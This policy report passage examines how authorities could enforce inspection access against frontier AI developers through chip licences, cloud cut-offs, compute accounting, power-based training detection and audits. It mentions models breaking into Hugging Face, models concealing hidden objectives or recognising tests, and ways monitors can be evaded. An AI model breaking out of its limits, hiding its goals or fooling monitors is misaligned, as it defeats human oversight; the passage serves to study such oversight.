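Compensation would shift some of that cost to the public. In the earlier example of a trigger with a ten-day cure period, the authority wrongly penalised about one company a year. If each mistake led to a ten-day halt, paying for the idle chips would cost the public about $48 million a year. Fines from companies that did refuse could cover some of it.

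Existing law is less generous. American courts usually require a private party that obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the injunction proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission owed Deutsche Telekom about €1.8 million in interest on part of a fine that it had to return. The interest compensated the company for losing the use of its money, so the ruling offers little help to a developer whose rival overtook it during a halt.

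An AI law could compensate developers for idle chips and staff, which they can prove with invoices, but not for a lost lead, whose value they could inflate. The money should come from general public funds, because if it came from the inspectors' own budget, one expensive mistake might leave them unable to afford the next demand, and developers would know that.

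## Could chips and cloud providers carry out the sanction?

Every halt described so far depends on the developer stopping its own machines, as OpenAI does through Control Room. A halt would be harder to evade if someone else could carry it out, either the company that rents out the chips or a regulator acting through the chips. Cloud providers can already cut off a customer, but AI chips that stop when a regulator withholds permission are still at the research stage.

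### A permit that runs out

A chip licence works much like prepaid credit on a phone. Engineers call the idea offline licensing, because the chip needs no internet connection and someone can deliver the licence on a memory stick. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The regulator writes a small file for one chip. It identifies the chip, carries its own serial number and states how many clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's work) the chip may run.
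2. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.
3. When the chip starts, it confirms that nobody has altered its basic software, then looks in its memory for a valid licence that it has not used before.
4. If it finds one, it adds the permitted cycles to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
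5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it has none, it sends an error message requesting more.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes chips that run at reduced capacity, instead of stopping completely, until the owner gets a new licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a design in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, and notes that it resembles a scheme Intel already uses to sell extra processor features.

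This makes a sanction automatic and reversible. The regulator imposes it by withholding the next permit, and the chips stop once they use up the permits they have. To lift it, the regulator sends a new permit, and engineers resume the run from its last checkpoint. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) argues that no other remote off-switch is reliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but cannot forge a valid permit. The UN's snapback on Iran had a similar default, since sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

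Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require a licence for very large training runs, which an authority would grant to developers that had passed an audit. If a developer shut out its auditors, its run would stop when the licence expired, without anyone having to collect a fine first.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the sanction takes effect. If each licence covers 30 days of normal work and the developer refuses access at a random moment, the chips keep running for 15 days on average. With weekly licences, the average is three and a half days. Chips can store spare licences so that a late renewal does not interrupt them, but each spare delays the sanction by its full length.

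A regulator could also raise the pressure in steps by issuing smaller allowances. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day whether or not they were running. If the regulator issued four-fifths of the usual weekly allowance, the run would stop for 1.4 days a week, costing the developer about $6.7 million in idle chips. Issuing half the allowance would raise that to $16.8 million a week.

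A chip can check the signature on a licence but can't detect whether a developer's staff answered an inspector's questions, so someone still has to decide whether the developer has refused access. A slow licensing office would also stop companies that had done nothing wrong, just as a slow evaluator would under a law that treats silence as refusal. Legislators could avoid this by having the office's software renew every licence unless an official has recorded a refusal.

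### A second processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. The second processor could sign records of the chip's work and prove, for example, that a training run used less than a stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. It could also block work that broke a rule.

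If someone tried to open the enclosure, separate circuits would wipe the chip's keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Nobody could trigger these circuits remotely, so the only remote sanction available to a regulator would be withholding a licence, a step it could reverse.

A flexHEG could also require a licence for large training runs, while a "baseline ruleset" would always allow small clusters and models that the authorities had approved. A developer under sanction could then keep serving its customers with an approved model while its new training run was halted, which would spare the hospitals and software firms that a sales restriction hurts. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline rules, because it would be difficult to force owners to install the correction.

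Another proposal would slow the links between chips, since a frontier run needs thousands of chips exchanging data. Under a "fixed set" design, chips communicate at full speed only within an authorised group. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doubt that this will work for long, because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across machines with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The limit would also be a poor sanction for refusing access, because it would apply to every buyer from the day of purchase and a developer would gain nothing by admitting inspectors.

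### Cutting off a cloud customer

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, reduce the number of chips it may use or refuse to run a model. Ansari rates this power as ready today. Providers can also see large runs, because their billing systems record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software that reads such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

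A cut-off would work best against developers that rent their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for much of theirs. But their providers include Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic. Google also sells rival models. A provider might resist cutting off a company it partly owns, or be too eager to cut off a competitor. An authority should therefore decide on any cut-off, and the provider should only carry it out.

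The order should also require the provider to keep the developer's checkpoints and reserve the chips it was using. Otherwise the provider could rent the chips to someone else, and a developer that granted access after a week might wait months to restart. Inspectors may also need the checkpoints.

American law already uses cloud providers to control exports. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required them to identify foreign customers and report large training runs by foreigners. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries such as China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The House has also passed a bill that would let the department license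 remote use of chips. These measures target security threats, and an authority would need a separate legal power to cut off a developer for refusing inspectors.

### What is ready

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by purpose (monitoring, verification and enforcement) and rates how close each is to use. The table lists the ratings most relevant to an access demand.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Effect on a developer that refuses access |
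|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider suspends a customer | Deployable now | Stops rented chips only |
| Inspectors visit a data centre | Deployable now | Can confirm a halt, but needs many staff |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term | Shows whether chips have moved |
| Site's cables and layout limit cluster size | Near-term | Limits every run, whether or not the developer complies |
| Chip slows or stops without a licence | Needs research and development | Stops runs on any chip with the mechanism |
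| Guarantee processor proves claims about a run | Needs research and development | Provides evidence, and can also block work |
| Chips have built-in connection limits | Speculative | Limits every run, whether or not the developer complies |
| Several parties must approve a run | Speculative | Lets one party block the run if all must sign |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If the firms started in December 2026, licensed chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, governments may have less influence over chip production, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel now dominate at the leading edge.

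Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about a simple licence. They think chipmakers could add one to existing chips through a firmware update after less than a year of research, but that it would be easy to tamper with. This is compatible with Ansari's rating, which is for licences enforced in hardware. Ansari also argues that a breakable control can be enough if breaking it leaves the company worse off than obeying and leaves evidence for inspectors to find. By that standard, even a weak licence might work against a frontier developer, since tampering with thousands of chips would involve many employees and turn a dispute over access into deliberate fraud.

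A working switch would need other institutions to support it. Al Ramiah and colleagues designed a "Compute Pause Button" to stop all training above a set amount of compute, and they identify three points at which governments could intervene. The technical point covers controls in the hardware, such as licences and caps on the compute a chip may perform. The traceability point covers records of who makes, owns and uses chips, and the regulatory point covers legal tools such as export controls and production quotas. They argue that the pause would fail if any of the three were missing. A sanction on a single developer would also need all three, because the authority must know which chips are the developer's before it can withhold their licences, and a law must allow it to do so.

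The plan also includes model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights and an outside body holds the key. A developer could finish and test a model but not release it until it let the inspectors in. Locking would not prevent internal use, and OpenAI was using its models internally when the models broke into Hugging Face.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress is closer to requiring chips that report their location than to requiring chips that need a licence. Its main concern is smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

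The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to carry a safeguard against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

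Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with two others that would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

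The Commerce Department would choose the safeguard. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options, which are inspections, statements from the company, and signals that reveal a chip's location. If a chip answers a trusted server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because even at the speed of light a signal could not make a longer round trip in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

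Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version called only for "periodic" audits, when inspections need to be random or at very short notice. That version also gave the department a year to impose the requirement.

The industry's position has been inconsistent. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its location-checking software. The software covers more than 100,000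 processors, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

None of this would stop a training run. The act would help officials find a chip, and it covers only chips that leave the country, so it would not affect a developer training a model in Texas. The act might make licensing easier later, because a licence also requires a chip that can prove its identity to a server.

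### Would a defiant developer use other chips?

Two of the flexHEG's designers doubt that its power to block work adds much when only some data centres have the mechanism (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). A developer willing to break the rules openly would move its work to chips without it. For a developer that wants to be seen to obey, chips that only verify what it is doing would be nearly as useful as chips that can also block work.

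The strength of this objection depends on how many other chips the developer can use. Suppose licensed chips do 30% of the work on a 90-day run. If the authority stops them and the other chips keep running, the run takes about 129 days. If licensed chips do 90% of the work, stopping them extends the run to 900 days.

The objection also applies more to a government with a secret data centre than to a company that stalls. A company would have to buy, house and power tens of thousands of unlicensed chips without its staff, suppliers or investors telling anyone. Most developers that keep inspectors out are more likely to argue about confidentiality than to defy an order openly. Their aim is to delay, and a licence that expires next week leaves them little time to do so.

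Aarne and Petrie still see some uses for enforcement. A developer could commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to revoke the rules early, and prove to others that it had done so. For example, if Anthropic set its chips to require a monthly signature from its embedded evaluators, it could not abandon its promise of access halfway through a run.

Chips could also block the transfer of a model's weights to any device outside an approved group. A developer that switched to unrestricted chips could not move its existing models to them.

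The authority can also refuse to renew licences for chips that have been smuggled abroad or that a government claims to have lost. Aarne and Petrie add that if nearly all new data-centre chips had the mechanism, rule-breakers would have few other chips to use.

### Who holds the switch

Officials who grant chip licences could misuse that power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without giving a reason. If officials could also withhold chip licences without giving a reason, they could stop a company's research as well as its sales.

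Aarne and Petrie would spread this power among several governments. If a licence from any one of them were enough, a chip would stop only when all of them refused. A national law could also let a court issue licences, so that a developer that won its case could get one even if the regulator refused. The baseline ruleset would limit the damage until then.

A thief who stole the signing key could license chips that the authority meant to stop, but could not use the key to stop anyone else's. A failure at the licensing office could do more harm, because if it outlasted the chips' remaining allowance, it would stop every chip that relied on the office, including those of companies that had admitted inspectors. Spare licences would allow time for repairs, but would also delay the sanction.

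Aarne and Petrie also worry that one country might find a flaw that let it quickly remove the restrictions on many of its chips while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that relied on chips to enforce the rules.

### Private data centres and older chips

Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres, which no outside cloud provider can switch off. A chip licence works the same way whoever owns the data centre, which is its main advantage over a cloud cut-off. Google designs its own AI chips, so a licensing law would have to cover it as a chipmaker too.

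The chips in those buildings today lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose using chipmakers' records to take a census of the chips, after which manufacturers would recall and refit some of them. They expect the census to find nearly all the chips, because a few multinational companies own most AI chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres.

Old chips would matter less as new ones were added. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, today's chips would make up a sixteenth of the total after four years. Better training methods would let developers do more with those old chips, but Aarne and Petrie argue that companies with more compute would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against the risks. An authority that only wants to inspect the leading developers could therefore accept that old chips lack the mechanism.

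Until licensed chips are common, an authority that orders a halt at a developer's own data centre will have to send people to check that the run has stopped. Electricity readings could help them, because a large run draws a lot of power for weeks, but the readings can't show whether the power is used for AI training or for something else, such as a climate simulation.

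## What can inspectors establish about a training run?

If a developer has kept good records, inspectors can show how it trained a particular model and roughly how much compute its chips supplied. They cannot yet rule out a smaller run that the developer left out of its records. No test of a finished model can prove that it has no hidden dangerous behaviour.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors check that the developer's declarations are accurate, and that the declared models, data and code meet the rules. They also check that the developer did not use its declared chips for undeclared work, and that it has no undeclared chips. The paper is about treaties between states, but the tasks apply equally to a company. A developer that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are weakest, so doing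 three tasks well does not make up for failing at the fourth.

| Claim to test | Best evidence | Strength in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute the run used | Chip counts, billing records, job logs, power readings | Good, but the margin of error can exceed a whole smaller run |
| What data the run used | Signed records of training steps, with a sample re-run | Strong in experiments on small models |
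| The declared run produced the declared model | Checkpoints, with the training between them re-run | Strong if the developer registered the checkpoints in advance |
| No other large run took place | Compute accounts, power meters, network monitors, staff | Weak, and weaker for smaller runs |
| What the model can do | Tests of the model | Strong for showing that an ability exists, weak for showing that it does not |
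| The safeguards are in place | Tests of the product on sale, configuration records | Fairly strong on the day of the test, but the developer can change the product later |

### Counting the compute

Inspectors can estimate how much compute a developer used by multiplying four numbers, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out:

compute = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × running time × number of chips

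Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 35% of it, so the total is about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer has declared a single run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors should ask what the other 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP was used for, since it is enough for seven runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25.

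The developer may reply that its chips achieved only 26% utilisation, which would explain the whole gap. If inspectors know the utilisation only to within five percentage points, they cannot account for about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take up 13 points of utilisation, which is hard to attribute to that uncertainty. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up only 1.3 points and could go unnoticed within it.

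Inspectors can run part of the declared work on similar chips to see how fast it should go. If the developer's job took much longer than expected from this test, or drew more power than it needed, other work may have been sharing the chips. For rented chips, inspectors can also use the cloud provider's billing records and allocation logs, which the developer does not control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total usage twice a year. A three-month run could start and finish between two reports, so an authority enforcing access would need the figures monthly or on request.

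### Detecting training from electricity use

In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power readings wrongly suggest AI training. Two studies have since done so.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect training from a whole site's power use. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, and the detector tracks it with a method from sonar. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

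The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising a training run, and only one worked well. Even with that disguise, a full day of power readings exposed at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model while using the disguise, which a developer in a race could hardly accept. However, all the power readings were simulated, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

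*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23.4 hours of real measurements from a sensor clamped to the power cable of a single chip. Its detector was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

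One alarm is too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If the observed rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the detector on a job they know is training, but this exposes only some bad recordings.

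### Re-running parts of a run

Inspectors can check a declared run without repeating all of it:

1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data, code and settings it used between them.
2. It sends the inspectors a fingerprint of each checkpoint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the file from it.
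3. The inspectors choose a few intervals between checkpoints at random.
4. The developer produces the checkpoints for those intervals, and the inspectors confirm that they match the fingerprints.
5. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, the inspectors repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the result with the later one.

The developer must send the fingerprints before the inspectors choose which intervals to re-run. Otherwise, it could prepare convincing checkpoints for only those intervals. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one party carries out for another, uses this order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the model's design and training data, because the trusted computer receives the full training record. Developers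 will resist handing over this record because it contains most of what they want to keep secret.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a working version that reveals much less. The software adds a signed entry to a record at every training step and re-runs about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, on the developer's own chips. An outsider can check the record with a single processor core, without learning the training method. The record can also show whether the developer used a particular piece of data. In experiments on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system caught nearly every change to the data that was large enough to corrupt a model.

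The chance of detection rises with the number of steps the developer falsified. If the software re-runs each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10% for ten false steps, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A frontier run can have a great many steps, so a developer could falsify a small part of it and probably avoid detection.

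The software slowed training by up to 19%. A slowdown that large would add 17 days to a 90-day frontier run. At the earlier figures of $4.8 million a day for chips and $10 million a day for a later release, the delay would cost about $250 million, five times the $50 million the example company expected to pay for admitting inspectors. An authority might therefore require signed records only for the largest runs, or accept checkpoint fingerprints, which cost far less.

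Liu and Sharma designed the system to make research papers easier to trust. It rests on the assumption that a trainer cannot forge the sealed program that signs the record. Each record covers only one run, so a developer could produce a flawless record of that run while carrying out a second one elsewhere.

### Network monitors, site visits and staff

Network monitors could help find that second run. Devices attached to a data centre's cables would record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and analysts would compare it with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues think that monitoring all the traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, because chipmakers build many of those connections into or beside the chip. Monitors that can be added to existing sites cover only part of the traffic, and encrypted traffic is useless without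 the key.

Site visits are simpler. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that anyone inside a large AI data centre can recognise it immediately. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the heat shows up in infrared images from satellites or aircraft. Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with purchase records and confirm that a halted run has stopped, but they cannot tell from a visit what the chips were doing a month earlier.

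Inspectors can learn about a hidden training run from the developer's staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A developer that hides a large run has to keep many such people quiet. Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme in which employees could confidentially read some of the claims their company had made to inspectors. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for the company to suppress a report, and could offer rewards and accept anonymous tips. Interviews would work similarly, but inspectors would look for contradictions between employees' accounts.

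These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they are. A company could give a secret project to a few trusted people, and there will be fewer human witnesses as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Inspectors also need the freedom to follow up what they hear. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on the outside researchers who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The company and the researchers agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

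### How the methods support one another

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, network monitors, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Intelligence work suits treaties better than the regulation of a company. Each layer could in principle cover all four of the inspectors' tasks, so an authority would not depend on any single one.

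The layers also make one another harder to defeat. A developer needs technicians to defeat a power meter, and any of them might report the tampering. If three layers each missed a hidden run 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice some failures are related, since a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

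Baker and colleagues judge that authorities could quickly start using the layers that rely on people, but that developers will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The experiments on power readings and signed records are part of that progress, but none involved a real frontier run.

### How much access does an audit need?

Inspectors also have to test the model, because knowing how a developer trained it is not enough to determine whether it is safe to use. Goyal and colleagues measured how audit results depend on three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the program that analyses the answers. They trained automated auditors for three tasks and varied the resources separately and together.

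The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two categories. More queries and a larger analysis program helped, but access to the models' internals made little difference, because this kind of bias shows in a model's answers.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. Auditors who saw only the final answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors did steadily better as they saw more of the model's internals.

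The third task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal states scored 0.90. Those with 100 transcripts and access to one layer of the internal states scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

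The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie two of the models' detectors did no better than guessing. Deeper access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

The exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier models, since two of the tasks used tiny classifiers and the lies came from a standard test set. But the results suggest that an authority should state in its access demand what it wants to find out. Extra queries may be a fair substitute for internal access if the question is about bias, but a developer that offers them when inspectors suspect it of faking the answers is in effect refusing the demand.

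### Can tests of behaviour support what the law asks?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no behavioural test can verify some safety claims. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is tested would give the same answers as a model with no such objective, so the answers cannot distinguish them. Tests can show that a model has an ability or a bias, but not that it lacks a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that many presume evidence that a model lacks such traits.

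The argument holds for a model that conceals perfectly. A model that slipped up in 1% of independent tests would do so at least once in 300 tests 95% of the time. But nobody knows how often a given model slips up, and a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

Their reading of the law is less convincing. They classify each text's implicit assumptions, and accept that a company may be able to comply through documents and self-assessment. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires proof that a model has no hidden objective, so a developer can comply with both without anyone knowing whether its model has one. This is more a weakness in the laws than a demand for impossible evidence.

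Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. An independent body would check simple detectors that read the model's internal states, experiments that disable parts of the model, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. The detectors would have to score at least 0.95 on the scale that Goyal and colleagues used. Some published detectors have met that threshold, but a score of 0.67 on unfamiliar lies would fall far short of it.

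Other evidence is mixed on whether access to a model's internals helps. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various tools for finding behaviours that researchers had planted in models. Tools that read internal states did worse than the best tools that used only questions and answers. Average success ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. But in an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. The training data may have mattered as much as the weights, so inspectors have reason to ask for both.

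Seth and Sankarapu accept that evidence from inside a model might turn out to be just as fragile. If it does, they think governments should narrow the claims that developers must support. It would be sensible to limit penalties in the same way, because no developer could comply with a law that required them to prove something unprovable.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much outsiders can rely on an audit. The access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier measure only what evaluators can see.

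| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, chain of thought, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, log samples, compute records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
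| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, full compute accounts, any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

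Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They thought that with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Those dates now look optimistic, because the best demonstrations of compute monitoring and signed records still involve a single chip, a simulation or a small model.

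An auditor therefore cannot yet certify that a developer has no undisclosed runs. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic provides much of what AAL-2 requires and some of what AAL-3 requires, but AAL-3 also requires automatic monitoring of every large run and a complete account of the company's compute. Cost is a smaller obstacle than technology, since even the higher levels would cost a small fraction of the $50 million in the earlier example.

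### What stays hard to see

Baker and colleagues studied only computing work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Much smaller workloads can fall within the margin of error and go undetected. Smaller runs increasingly matter, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Post-training is even harder to detect, because a short run with little compute can change how a model behaves or weaken its refusals. Kimpson and colleagues included eight small training jobs in the background of their simulated data centre, whether or not a large run was under way, and their detector is meant to ignore such jobs. To find out what a developer did in post-training, inspectors have to rely on its records and staff, and compare the model they audited with the one on sale.

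Inspectors cannot detect algorithmic ideas from electricity bills or chip counts, and an engineer can carry one in their head. Better algorithms also make hidden runs smaller. In the example above, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP took up 13 percentage points of utilisation. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, an equally capable run would take up about 4 points a year later and 1.4 points the year after, on the same chips. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot prevent breaches indefinitely, but they see it as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

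Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight could deteriorate, covering audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Inspectors who can no longer trust the audits would depend more on monitoring and investigations, which begin only once people are using the model or something has gone wrong.

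### Which findings should trigger a penalty?

An authority needs little more than a missed deadline to prove that a developer refused a demand for access. A hidden training run is harder to prove because the authority has to infer it from utilisation estimates, power readings or a former employee's account, all of which the developer's experts will dispute.

Suppose an authority meters 20 data centres and tests each one daily, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test. It would get about seven false alarms a year. If one developer a year hid a run, and the meters always caught it, only about one alarm in eight would be genuine, which is too few to justify an automatic fine.

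The same alarm is a good reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings first with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then with temporary pauses and partial penalties. An authority could make part of this automatic by letting an alarm trigger a demand for access, and a refusal trigger the penalty. An innocent developer could then end the matter by opening its logs. Eight extra visits a year would be a modest burden on the authority.

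Baker and colleagues point out that a rule can treat refusing access either as a breach in itself or as a sign that the developer has broken the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The second approach is riskier for AI, because a developer that refused access only to protect its trade secrets might be unable to prove its innocence by granting access later.

An authority can also make some breaches easier to prove by requiring records in advance. If a developer must file a fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day it saves the checkpoint, anyone can see when a fingerprint is missing or does not match, and an automatic penalty would rarely be wrong. This requirement would not expose a developer that kept an entire run secret, because nobody would know to expect fingerprints. In that case the authority would need a witness or a large unexplained gap in the compute accounts,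 and it should have to prove the breach at a hearing before imposing a penalty.

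## How much must a developer reveal to inspectors?

A developer has to show inspectors whatever they need to answer their question, but it rarely has to let them take that material away. Many disputes over secrecy are about who inspects, what they may copy and what may be published, and an authority can set rules for all three. Secrecy is therefore seldom a good reason to refuse an inspection altogether.

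### Four kinds of secret

The developer owns the model weights, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite Meta's LLaMA in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone then posted the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Inspectors need to run a model, read its internal states and sometimes train it further. They can do all of this while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

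Algorithmic methods also belong to the developer, and if they leak, the developer loses part of its lead and its rivals may speed up. Inspectors usually need to know whether a method creates a particular risk, not how to reproduce it. For example, penalising what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. Inspectors would want to know whether the developer did this and in which runs, but could do without the other details of the training method.

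Customers' data belongs to people who had no say in the inspection. A leak could expose a patient's illness or a company's plans. EU data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the 3% maximum for refusing a model evaluation. Inspectors need this data mainly to investigate misuse or an incident. Software can replace names with codes, but each person should keep the same code throughout, or inspectors will miss an attacker who worked across several conversations.

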